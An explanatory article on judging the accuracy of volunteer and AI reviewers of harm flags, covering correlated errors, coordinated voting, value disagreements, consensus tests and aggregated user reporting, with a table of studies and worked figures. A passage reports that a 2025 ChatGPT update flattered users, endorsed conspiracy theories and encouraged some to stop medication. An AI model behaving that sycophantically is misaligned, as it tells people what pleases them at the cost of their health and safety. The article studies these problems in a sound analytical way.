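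Two volunteers who copy each other could look like a harm platform's best reviewers, while careful volunteers who work alone look less accurate than they are. If the platform then gave more weight to volunteers with high estimated accuracy, it would reward copying.

Analysts can instead compare several models, each with a different form of dependence. But Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that with few tests, such models can fit almost equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy and prevalence. Few platforms will ever collect ten votes per flag, and according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

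### How reviewers come to share mistakes

The most obvious source of shared mistakes is a page that shows earlier votes. A tired volunteer who sees two yes votes may reasonably assume that the others read the flag carefully, and add a third yes without reading it.

Shared guidelines can have the same effect as copying. Suppose a badly written rule settles the verdict on 36% of flags, half of them yes and half no, for reasons unrelated to harm. If reviewers vote yes or no at random with equal probability on the rest, they will produce our table without seeing one another's votes. Shared training can also have this effect. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* (2018) gives the example of radiologists whose judgments are correlated because they trained in the same hospital.

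Some flags are also harder than others for every reviewer to judge. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that severe cases of a disease are easier to detect, so several tests tend to catch the same patients and miss the same patients. People without the disease can have something else, such as a different parasite, that makes several tests come back positive. The equivalent on a harm platform might be a history lesson that quotes a slur, which many hurried reviewers would mistake for abuse.

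Differences in difficulty can change our estimates a lot. Suppose that reviewers are always right on 36% of flags and toss coins on the other 64%, which are too hard for them, and that half the flags in each group are right. This again predicts 260, 240, 240 and 260. But reviewers are now right 68% of the time, not 80%, and the majority is wrong on about 320 flags instead of 104. A flag with three yes votes is right with probability 0.85 instead of 0.985, and one with two yes votes is a coin toss. (Two camps with different standards of harm could also produce these counts.)

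Reviewers' mistakes are also correlated when a company's fans or critics coordinate their votes. Because they all follow the same plan, ten of their votes give the platform no more information than one.

### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Asking several AI models may not give a platform independent verdicts. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that AI models had written about 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the feedback-writing models as valid or invalid. Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

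All 14 models missed the same 26% of invalid items, and all 14 caught the same 2%. If each had caught 20% of them independently, all 14 would have missed about 4% and caught almost none. The same items therefore seem to be hard for the models, whether because of similar training or because some mistakes are hard for any reader to catch.

Majority voting did little to fix this, catching only 19.2% of invalid items. Jain and colleagues caught 30.9% by rejecting any item that at least four models marked invalid, and they still accepted 95.5% of valid items, but they needed the human labels to choose this threshold.

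They also tried to estimate each writer's share of valid feedback with a model that, like the first view's, combines precision, sensitivity and specificity. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points, worse than simple voting on the same data. When they gave the model human labels for five of the six writers, the error for the sixth fell to 1.2 points. The study was about code, and newer models may catch more mistakes. Still, a platform that collects harm flags shouldn't treat 14 AI votes as 14 separate pieces of evidence until it has checked them against some human verdicts.

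### What the counts prove without independence

Even if we drop independence, the counts rule out some possibilities, as long as every flag has one right answer. On a unanimous flag, either all three votes are correct or none are. On a split flag, either two are correct or one is. Reviewers did as well as possible if the majority was always right, which would make their mean accuracy

(520 × 3 + 480 × 2) / 3,000 = 84%

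In the worst case, the majority was always wrong, and the figure would be 480/3,000, or 16%. The true figure must lie between the worst and best cases, however much reviewers copied one another.

The counts are consistent with any flag precision, but the precision limits what mean accuracy could be. If 700 of the flags were right, mean accuracy would have to be between 23% and 77%, and if 900 were right, between 40% and 60%. If all 1,000 were right, accuracy would be exactly 50%, because half the votes were yes.

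Corrada-Emmanuel turned this kind of reasoning into an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible number of right answers of each kind. If none of these possibilities lets all the reviewers meet the minimum, at least one must be below it. The alarm needs no gold labels and can't give a false alarm if a right answer exists. In a demonstration, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. One called ten pairs ties and the other only three. Their totals meant that they couldn't both be right more than half the time on all three kinds of verdict. Human experts' votes confirmed this, since one grader had recognised only one of seven ties, and the other only one of the four pairs in which the first answer was better.

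If our platform required every reviewer to be right at least 85% of the time, its votes would set off such an alarm, because the reviewers' mean accuracy can't be above 84%. A minimum of 80% wouldn't set it off. The alarm can't identify which reviewers fall below the minimum, and shared mistakes make it less sensitive. If reviewers copied one another on every flag, all the votes would be unanimous and mean accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

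In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes labels from disagreeing experts should also state what accuracy the disagreements allow. Our platform could write:

> "If every flag has one right answer, between 16% and 84% of our reviewers' votes were correct. This range holds whether or not the reviewers made their mistakes independently."

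The range is too wide to be very useful to most readers, but it shows how much the 80% estimate depends on the independence assumption.

### Hidden votes and random assignment

The easiest remedy is to hide earlier votes until a reviewer has submitted a verdict. To test for copying, the platform could also send 200 randomly chosen flags to new reviewers who can't see any votes. About 104 flags should be unanimous under the random-error account and about 50 under the copying account, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 14. A result in between, such as 80, would suggest that reviewers had copied on about 20% of flags.

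Hidden votes don't help if a bad guideline misleads everyone, or if some flags are hard for everyone. An expert audit can help with both. If the copying account is right, experts should uphold about the same share of flags in every vote group. In the audit we imagined for the third view, they upheld 96% of the flags with three yes votes and 4% of those with none, which would rule out that account. Auditing even ten flags from each of these two groups would be a useful check, if the experts don't rely on the same bad guideline.

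Random assignment makes campaigns harder. If volunteers choose which flags to judge, three campaigners can supply all the votes on a flag they care about. If the platform instead assigns three reviewers at random, campaigners who make up 10% of the pool will have a majority on only about 3% of flags, but that rises to 22% if they make up 30% of the pool. Random assignment therefore works best when it is also hard to open many accounts.

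### Models that allow shared mistakes

Statisticians can add terms to a latent-truth model for pairs of reviewers who tend to err together. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so lost little precision in their simulations with five tests. We can't follow this advice with our present data, because three votes per flag are only just enough to fit the model without these terms.

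More votes per flag would help, but the platform would also need to know which reviewers share mistakes. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) simulated four or five tests, with patterns of dependence based on HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. When the model specified which tests were dependent, its estimates were much less biased than those of a model that assumed independence. Some bias remained in the more complex settings with 2,000 patients, even when the model had the correct form.

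They also allowed for dependence between every possible pair of tests, using a technique that pulls weak dependences towards zero. This worked fairly well when tests shared mistakes only on sick patients. When tests shared mistakes on both sick and healthy patients, the calculations often failed to settle on an answer. When they did settle, the model identified only 13% to 15% of the true dependences with 2,000 patients. The second case is more relevant to a harm platform, because people who copy votes will do so on right and wrong flags alike.

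Knowing the correct answer for a few cases can make the choice of model less important. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, from the US National Institutes of Health, describes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd in which gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. An audit of 200 flags could therefore improve a latent-truth model and also provide a separate estimate.

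### Finding coordinated reviewers

If honest reviewers err independently, their accuracies and the flag precision determine how often any two of them should agree. Reviewers who coordinate usually break this pattern. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the agreement rates between all pairs to sort reviewers into two groups. To decide which group is honest, they need either one reviewer the platform trusts or the assumption that most reviewers are honest. They then merge the suspected group's labels into a single vote. With a trusted reviewer, the method can in principle work even when most reviewers are hostile.

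For yes/no votes, it requires at least five honest reviewers with different patterns of error. It also needs enough shared flags to measure agreement, and a large volunteer pool may not have them. Finally, it assumes that campaigners don't look at honest reviewers' votes, which is another reason to hide those votes.

The greater danger is mistaking honest people for conspirators, as could happen with the insult that only speakers of a minority language understood. If the method put ten such speakers in the suspected group, the platform would count their ten informed votes as one. Before combining the votes, the platform should read the flags and look for other evidence of a plan, such as accounts that all joined on the same day.

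### The surprisingly popular answer

An informed minority may also know that it is a minority. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used this idea in a method they published in 2017. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 20 reviewers judge the insult. The 8 who speak the language vote yes, and they predict that 40% of reviewers will vote yes because they know that outsiders will miss it. The other 12 see nothing wrong, vote no, and predict that 10% will vote yes. The average prediction is (8 × 40 + 12 × 10) / 20, or 22%. The actual share of yes votes is 40%, so yes is surprisingly popular and the platform upholds the flag, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

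Unlike hidden votes and random assignment, the method can therefore correct a mistake that most reviewers share, as long as someone knows better. If all 20 reviewers trust the drug-dose guideline, they will all vote yes and predict that everyone else will too, so the second question adds no information. Campaigners could also cheat by voting yes and predicting that hardly anyone else will.

Even honest predictions can mislead the platform when the disagreement is about values. Suppose 8 of the 20 reviewers consider any friendly mention of alcohol harmful and know that most people disagree. They could give the same votes and predictions as the 8 who understood the insult, and the method would then uphold their flag too.

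## Can error be told apart from a difference in values?

The random-error account explains the votes on our 1,000 flags by assuming that each reviewer misjudges one flag in five. The same votes fit reviewers who never make a mistake. Suppose the reviewers belong to two camps of equal size with different standards of harm. Both camps consider 180 of the flags harmful and another 180 harmless. They disagree about the other 640, with each camp seeing harm in a different 320.

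The platform draws three reviewers at random, so each reviewer on a divided flag has an even chance of coming from the camp that says yes. The votes on the 640 divided flags should therefore split as they do on the 640 coin-toss flags in the copying account. Adding 180 flags with three yes votes and 180 with three no votes reproduces our table. We call this the *two-camps account*.

A latent-truth model would still estimate that reviewers are right 80% of the time. It would count about 600 of the 3,000 votes as mistakes, although the reviewers who cast them were only outnumbered on those flags. Collecting more votes might not help. Suppose one camp made up 60% of the pool and everyone judged every flag. The model would then treat the larger camp's standard as the truth and estimate that members of the smaller camp are right on 36% of flags, the share on which the camps agree. Since that is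 worse than guessing, it would treat each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

Flag precision doesn't have a single value in this account either. Half of the flags are right by each camp's standard, but only 18% are right by both, and 82% are right by at least one.

The platform can't choose between the two accounts with the votes it has, but it could collect data on which they differ.

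| | Random-error account | Two-camps account |
|---|---|---|
| Same reviewer, same flag, asked again | Same verdict 68% of the time | Same verdict every time |
| Two reviewers of the same flags | Every pair agrees on about 68% | Pairs agree on 100% or on about 36% |
| Ratio of the first two eigenvalues (explained below) | Very high | About 1.8 |

### Asking the same reviewer again

*Retest consistency* is how often a reviewer gives the same verdict on the same flag when asked again later. In the two-camps account it is 1.00. In the random-error account, a reviewer repeats a verdict by being right twice or wrong twice, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If the platform slipped 200 old flags back into its reviewers' queues, it should get 200 repeated verdicts under the two-camps account and about 136 under the random-error account. Chance would rarely move the second number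 by more than 13. The platform would have to wait long enough for reviewers to forget their first answers, but not so long that their opinions change.

A real platform would probably land somewhere in between. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out what to do with such a result. They define a person's *primary label* as the answer that the person would give most often if asked many times, and the *flip rate* as the chance that any one answer departs from it. On a yes/no question, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so

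self-disagreement = 2 × flip rate × (1 − flip rate)

and solving for the flip rate gives

flip rate = (1 − √(1 − 2 × self-disagreement)) / 2

Two reviewers of the same flag disagree 32% of the time in our data. Under the random-error account, reviewers would also contradict themselves on 32% of flags, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.20. A flip rate of 0 would mean they never contradicted themselves. If they contradicted themselves on 18% of flags, the flip rate would be 0.10. Most of the disagreement would then be stable, because two reviewers would still disagree about 22% of the time if everyone always gave their primary label.

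The *disagreement deconvolution* uses the flip rate to correct the votes on each item:

share who would usually say yes = (observed share − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose that a large panel gives a flag 80% yes votes. With a flip rate of 0.20, the corrected share is 100%, so all the no votes were slips. With a flip rate of 0, it stays at 80%, and a fifth of the panel really does see no harm.

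Gordon and colleagues studied how often people would agree with an automatic classifier, using 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity for Jigsaw, a Google unit. The dataset included 100,696 repeated annotations, and the average flip rate was 0.122. The best published classifier scored 0.95 against majority votes on ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one. But even an imaginary classifier that always matched the majority scored only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels, because so many people consistently disagreed with the majority.

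In a second dataset, where people rated web pages for adult content, the flip rate was only 0.054. Majority labels matched 79.1% of individual ratings before the correction and 79.5% after it, so nearly all of the disagreement was stable.

The correction is only approximate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The deconvolution closed about 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on primary labels. They also tried to estimate flip rates without repeating questions, by predicting each person's answers from those of similar people. For adult content, this gave a flip rate of 0.226, more than four times the rate measured by retesting. A platform that wants to know how often its reviewers contradict themselves should therefore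 ask them the same questions more than once.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that AI reviewers also contradict themselves when they rate the same text repeatedly. Reducing the randomness in an AI reviewer's answers often makes it more consistent, but doesn't make its standard of harm better or worse.

### Comparing every pair of reviewers

The platform has to compare reviewers with one another to find out whether people with stable opinions fall into camps, because retest consistency doesn't show this. In the two-camps account, members of the same camp agree on every flag, and members of different camps agree on 36%. Half of all pairs share a camp, so average agreement is 68%, the same as for every pair in the random-error account. Krippendorff's alpha pools the pairs, so it is 0.36 in both accounts.

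Even a few flags reviewed by the same people can separate the accounts. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time have a 2% chance of agreeing on ten flags in a row. In the two-camps account, half of all pairs would agree on all ten.

*Cultural consensus theory* offers a test for a whole group. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed it in the 1980s for anthropologists, who often ask people about their culture without knowing the culturally correct answers. The test has four steps:

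1. Ask the same reviewers to judge the same flags, and calculate the share of flags on which each pair agrees.
2. Correct each share for guessing. As with kappa at a chance agreement of one half, the corrected figure is 2 × share − 1. Agreement of 100% stays at 1, 68% becomes 0.36, and 36% becomes −0.28.
3. Arrange the corrected figures in a square table with one row and one column per reviewer, and run a factor analysis. This finds patterns, each of which gives every reviewer a score, and an *eigenvalue* for each pattern, which measures how much of the agreement it explains.
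4. Divide the largest eigenvalue by the second largest. By custom, a ratio of at least 3 indicates a single shared standard, provided that everyone's score on the first pattern is positive.

In the two-camps account, two patterns explain the whole table. In the first, every reviewer has the same score. In the second, the two camps have opposite scores. Divided by the number of reviewers, the eigenvalues are (1 − 0.28)/2 = 0.36 for the first pattern and (1 + 0.28)/2 = 0.64 for the second. The ratio is 0.64/0.36, about 1.8, so the reviewers fail the test. They also fail the condition on positive scores, because the camps have opposite scores in the stronger pattern.

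In the random-error account, every pair has a corrected agreement of 0.36. One pattern explains everything except chance variation, so the ratio is very high. Each reviewer's score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Anthropologists call this score *competence* and interpret it as the share of questions to which a person knows the answer. A reviewer who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest has the familiar accuracy of 80%.

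*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* used this test on 135 people who answered 234 questions. It lists the test's assumptions: each question has one culturally correct answer, people answer independently, and a person's competence is the same on every question. According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, researchers can assume that the group has more than one "correct" answer if the ratio is below 3.

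In *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication*, by contrast, the participants easily passed the test for consensus, with eigenvalues of 3.69 and 0.48, a ratio of about 7.7. The researchers removed eight people with competence scores below 0.30 before calculating the group's view of what the words meant. A harm platform that did the same could remove a small group with different values and then report a consensus.

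The threshold of 3 is also quite lenient. If two equal camps never err, the two eigenvalues are the shares of flags on which they agree and disagree. Camps that disagreed about 20% of flags would therefore have a ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4, and the reviewers would pass. Small camps are even easier to miss. If one camp in our example made up a tenth of the pool, the ratio would be about 10. The only warning would be its members' negative scores. *Physician professionalism* treats negative scores as a sign of more than one subgroup, but accepts up to 5% of them.

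Reviewers may also not divide into camps. Suppose each reviewer's personal standard departs from a common one on a fifth of the flags, with different flags for each person. Every pair would then agree on about 68% of flags, and the group would pass the test with a high ratio. Each person's own standard would appear in the results as a lack of competence. Retest consistency would still be 1.00, so a platform should measure it as well as agreement between reviewers. This case may be closer to reality than two camps, since individual differences mattered a good deal in the PLURIHARMS study.

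### How much overlap the tests need

All of the tests except the retest need overlap between reviewers. Most pairs of reviewers in a large volunteer pool share no flags, so the platform would have to recruit a smaller group to judge a shared set.

*Physician professionalism* calculated that it needed at least 28 people in each group, given an average competence of 0.5 and its chosen level of certainty. A platform that suspects its reviewers form two equal groups, but doesn't know who belongs to which, would need about 56 reviewers to get 28 from each. Having them all judge the same 50 flags would take 2,800 votes, slightly fewer than our platform has already collected.

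Reviewers can't skip many flags either. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* dropped two respondents who had left more than 10% of the cultural questions unanswered and filled in the other respondents' missing answers at random. That works in a survey where nearly everyone answers nearly every question, but not on a platform where almost all the possible votes are missing.

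A more elaborate statistical model can extract some information from such sparse data. Thorpe, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Using a cognitive model to understand crowdsourced data from citizen scientists*, studied volunteers who listened for nine species of frog in 1,260 half-minute recordings from a pool in Australia. The typical volunteer judged only four or five recordings. The researchers fitted a Bayesian version of cultural consensus theory instead of using the eigenvalue test. The model estimates how likely each call is, how competent each volunteer is, and how readily a volunteer says yes when guessing.

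They first ran simulations to measure how missing votes affected the model's rankings. With half of the votes missing, the model's ranking of the recordings for one simulated species had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking. With 98.5% missing, as in the real data, the correlation fell to 0.68, and to 0.44 for a rarer species.

An expert had also listened to every recording, which provided a check on the volunteers' consensus. The table shows how often each method matched the expert. The last two columns overstate how well their methods would do in practice, because they use whichever cutoff for "yes" worked best in hindsight.

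| Frog | Majority vote | Votes, best cutoff | Model, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped Marsh Frog | 74% | 81% | 88% |
| Peron's Tree Frog | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| Giant Burrowing Frog | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Blue Mountains Tree Frog | 49% | 52% | 52% |

In a second round, volunteers listened for only two species, and the model lost its advantage. For the Giant Burrowing Frog, it matched the expert on 73% of recordings, compared with 74% for majority vote. Thorpe and colleagues think the model had too few answers from each person to estimate their competence.

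The expert heard the Blue Mountains Tree Frog in 3.6% of recordings, but according to the volunteers' consensus it called very often. The volunteers may have confused it with Peron's Tree Frog, since both species grumble. Whether a frog called is a question of fact, so the disagreement did not come from a difference in values. Yet a volunteer who always mistakes one grumble for the other would give the same answer on a retest and agree with everyone who makes the same mistake.

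### When both answers seem reasonable

Some reviewers may think that more than one rating of a flag is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It can arise when the reviewer lacks context, such as who was using the chatbot, or when the instructions don't fully define the property being rated. Most review forms still require reviewers to choose one answer.

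Guerdan and colleagues therefore split a rating into three parts: the set of answers that a person considers reasonable, any error in reporting that set, and the choice of a single answer from it. The third part alone could produce our table. Suppose that everyone agrees on 360 of our flags, half of them harmful and half not, and finds both answers reasonable on the other 640. If reviewers choose at random on those 640, the platform gets the same counts of 260, 240, 240 and 260. Retest consistency is 0.68 and every pair of reviewers agrees on 68% of flags, just as in the random-error account, although nobody has misread anything. Low retest consistency therefore doesn't prove that reviewers make mistakes.

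The remedy is to give the form an option for every set of reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, nobody can otherwise recover those sets from forced choices. For a yes/no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling people to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. On our platform, torn reviewers would then say "maybe" to the 640 flags, while members of two camps would still say yes or no.

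The format also affects which AI model a platform would choose as a reviewer. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual check against forced human answers could select an AI judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In a toxic-comment example from an earlier version of the paper, Mistral Small ranked seventh under the usual check but first under theirs. However, the toxicity dataset contained only forced answers, so they had to assume how often people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it, and the best judge changed with that assumption.

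A "maybe" option could also save money. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form with an option for every set of answers was about as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ordinary form.

### Hateful or merely offensive

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for differences in values in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 950 posts had split votes. No annotator chose "normal" for 405 of these (42.6%), so the disagreement was only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

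This could mean that people draw the line in different places, but careless readers would also find such posts hard to classify. HateXplain can help check because its annotators highlighted the words behind their choices. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. Among pairs who chose different labels on these posts, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

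These people had evidently noticed the same words, which counts against simple inattention but doesn't rule out other mistakes. Someone who doesn't realise that a writer is quoting a slur to condemn it would highlight the same slur as everyone else.

Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three votes per post can't separate different thresholds from noise. The data also lack retests and information about the annotators' backgrounds. But 106 annotators each labelled at least 50 of the posts used for training, so checking whether the same people were consistently strict across posts might reveal more.

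### A written rule for each annotator

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct annotators' standards from their past labels. They began with an AI-generated list of concepts that matter for safety, such as weapons or a chatbot that changes the subject. Software marks which concepts occur in each text, and a simple program then finds the combinations that best predict when a given annotator says "unsafe". The result is an *annotator policy model*, which people can read as a set of rules and compare with another annotator's.

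To test the method, one AI annotator was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The reconstructed rules reflected this difference. For ordinary AI annotators, the rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on held-out texts.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared the rules behind each human rater's labels with those behind the safety experts' labels for the 350 chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot's reply was harmless. The task was to judge the reply, so the researchers classify this as a misunderstanding. Retesting the same raters probably wouldn't reveal it, since they would misread the instructions in the same way.

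Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues blame the policy, which didn't clearly cover such cases. They also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call that unsafe.

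This is more informative than a disagreement rate, because the platform learns what people are reacting to. But the researchers had to decide for themselves whether a rule was a mistake, by comparing it with the instructions, and they acknowledge that unclear wording and different values are often hard to tell apart. The rules also allow a concept to make a text look unsafe but not safer, so the model can't easily represent someone who accepts a risky diet answer because it carries a warning. And a volunteer who has judged ten flags hasn't provided enough labels to fit such a model.

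### Mistakes that look like values

A stable misconception can pass every statistical test for a difference in values. Suppose our platform rewrote its guideline last year but only half of the reviewers received the new version. If the two versions give different answers on 640 flags, retest consistency will be 1.00, pairs will agree on 100% or 36% of flags, and the ratio will be 1.8. To a statistician, these results would fit the two-camps account, even though the solution would be to send everyone the same document.

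Carelessness can also look like a difference between groups. Suppose that 30% of flags are harmful by a standard that two groups share. One group reads every flag. The other, recruited through a site that pays per vote, answers half of them by tossing a coin. The careful group says yes to 30% of flags and the careless one to 40%, so the careless group would appear more sensitive to harm. Measuring retest consistency separately for each group would reveal the problem, since it would be 1.00 for the careful group and about 0.63 for the careless one. It wouldn't reveal people who click yes on everything, because their answers are always consistent. To detect them, the platform needs a few flags whose answers are obvious.

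Vague wording can produce disagreements that look like errors or differences in values. If a form has reviewers mark whether an output is "harmful" without specifying to whom, one reviewer may think of the user and another of the public. Reviewers who consistently use the same reading will look like a group with shared values, and a reviewer who switches between readings from day to day will look careless.

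### What reasons, clearer rules and separate questions add

The platform can ask reviewers to give reasons, though Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may justify it afterwards. Reasons are most useful when they contain something the platform can check. If one reviewer of the diet answer writes "there was no warning" and another writes "a child would ignore the warning", staff can look at the transcript and see that the first reviewer missed a line. The second reviewer has made a prediction, which research on how children use chatbots might help test. A third who writes "adults may take this risk if they want to" has stated a value. Reasons can also show that a flag was unclear, which was the usual problem with poorly endorsed reports in WeAudit.

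To find out how much of the disagreement comes from vague wording, the platform could give a random half of its reviewers a clearer rule and the rest the old one. If the reviewers with the clearer rule agree with each other more than the rest do, the old wording caused some of the disagreement. But Gordon and colleagues cite research in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

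If reviewers agree more under a clearer rule, they may have understood the question better, or they may have put aside their own standard and applied the platform's. The reason doesn't matter much if the platform wants to know whether a rule was broken, but if it wants to know whether people see harm, a strict rule could hide the difference the platform is trying to measure. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks an AI system to encourage "a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that phrase precise without choosing between different people's ideas of brotherhood.

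The form could avoid some of this by asking separate questions: what the diet answer recommends, how likely a reader is to be hurt by following it, and whether that risk is acceptable. If two reviewers disagree about what the answer recommends, their disagreement is factual and staff can settle it. If they agree on the recommendation and the likelihood of harm but not on whether the risk is acceptable, they probably have different values. Disagreements about the likelihood of harm are the hardest to classify, because people can have good reasons to differ about a risk when the evidence is thin.

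The platform can also test whether facts change people's minds. Suppose it takes 200 flags on which two reviewers disagreed. For a random 100 of them, staff check the facts and send both reviewers a short summary. Then all the reviewers vote again. Of the pairs who received the facts, 40 agree, compared with 10 of the pairs who were only asked again. Missing or mistaken facts therefore seem to account for about 30% of these disagreements, plus or minus 11 points. The comparison group is needed because some people change their answers when asked twice. The 60 flags on which reviewers still disagree after reading the summary are the best candidates for contested flags, although some of those disagreements may be over a fact that the staff didn't check.

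## Should single flags be scored at all?

All the methods so far start from reviewers' verdicts on single flags. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) would start from the number of similar flags instead. They argue that many similar bad experiences with a chatbot are evidence about the system, whereas one person's may be a fluke.

In *aggregated individual reporting*, people report their experiences with one system, and an administrator combines the reports as they arrive and acts when they show certain patterns. This definition excludes a database of news stories about many AI systems and a form that only passes on reports one by one, as FLARE-AI does.

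### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People posted examples online, including some in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X served as a crude reporting system by showing that many kinds of users had noticed the same behaviour. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. National magazines covered those stories, but OpenAI did nothing comparable to withdrawing the update. The comparison is suggestive at best, since an update is much easier to withdraw than a problem that develops over weeks of conversation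 is to fix.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how combined feedback can miss a problem that individual testers notice. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the update, and their combined feedback looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. Combined user feedback helped the update pass its tests, and a few days later it helped reveal the problem. Counting reactions is useful only if people are judging the right thing, and users may like an answer that could hurt them.

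### Comparing reports with users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned the idea into a statistical test of whether each group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users, where the platform chooses β. Groups can overlap and don't have to be demographic. For example, a drug regulator could test batches of a medicine, and an AI platform could test languages or versions of a model.

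Suppose a group with 10% of a platform's 10,000 users files 30 of 100 reports. That is three times the number expected from its share of users, but the amount of harm it implies depends on how readily people report. The table assumes that every report is true and that each harm affects a different user.

| | Everyone reports 10% of harms | The group reports 30% of harms, others 10% |
|---|---|---|
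| Harms in the group (1,000 users) | 300, or 30% of users | 100, or 10% of users |
| Harms among others (9,000 users) | 700, or 7.8% of users | 700, or 7.8% of users |
| Group's rate divided by the average rate | 3.0 | 1.25 |

If everyone is equally likely to report harm, the group suffers harm at three times the average rate. If its members are three times as likely to report as other people, the figure drops to 1.25 times the average. Even that excess could easily be due to chance, since we would expect such a group to file 25 of the 100 reports if it suffered harm at the same rate as everyone else.

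Dai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

group's harm rate / average harm rate ≥ β / b

where b is an upper limit on how far the group's number of reports per harm exceeds the average for all users. In the table's last column, b is 2.4 rather than 3, because the group's own reports raise the average. The formula allows for false reports, since b counts every report, but the platform can't work out b from the reports alone. It has to assume a value or study how people report.

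The test can also miss a group that rarely complains. Suppose another group makes up 10% of users and files 10 of 100 reports, its expected share, but its members are only a third as likely as other users to report a harm. The group then suffers 25% of all harms, or 2.5 times the average rate, and the test does not detect the disparity.

### Testing as the reports arrive

If a group makes up 10% of a platform's users and the platform tests only once, after 100 reports, it needs 16 reports from that group to conclude at the usual 5% level that the group is overrepresented. If it ran such a single-use test after every new report, it would eventually raise a false alarm about almost any group.

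Dai and colleagues offer several ways around this. The most useful works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. A simple version for our example, with β set to 1, starts with a score of 1. Each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files only its expected 10% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The score then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the platform checks it. The platform can therefore raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

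If the group steadily files 30% of reports, the score reaches 20 after about 25 reports. A platform that tests 20 groups at once needs a score of 400 to keep the same overall error rate, which takes about 50 reports. The published method adjusts the size of its bets as it goes, so it may take somewhat longer. Showing that the group files more than twice its share is harder. With β set to 2, even the best fixed bet would reach a score of only about 17 after 100 reports.

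The calculation treats reports as independent draws. A campaign that submits 30 copies of one complaint would violate that assumption, as would a viral post that prompts one group to report.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

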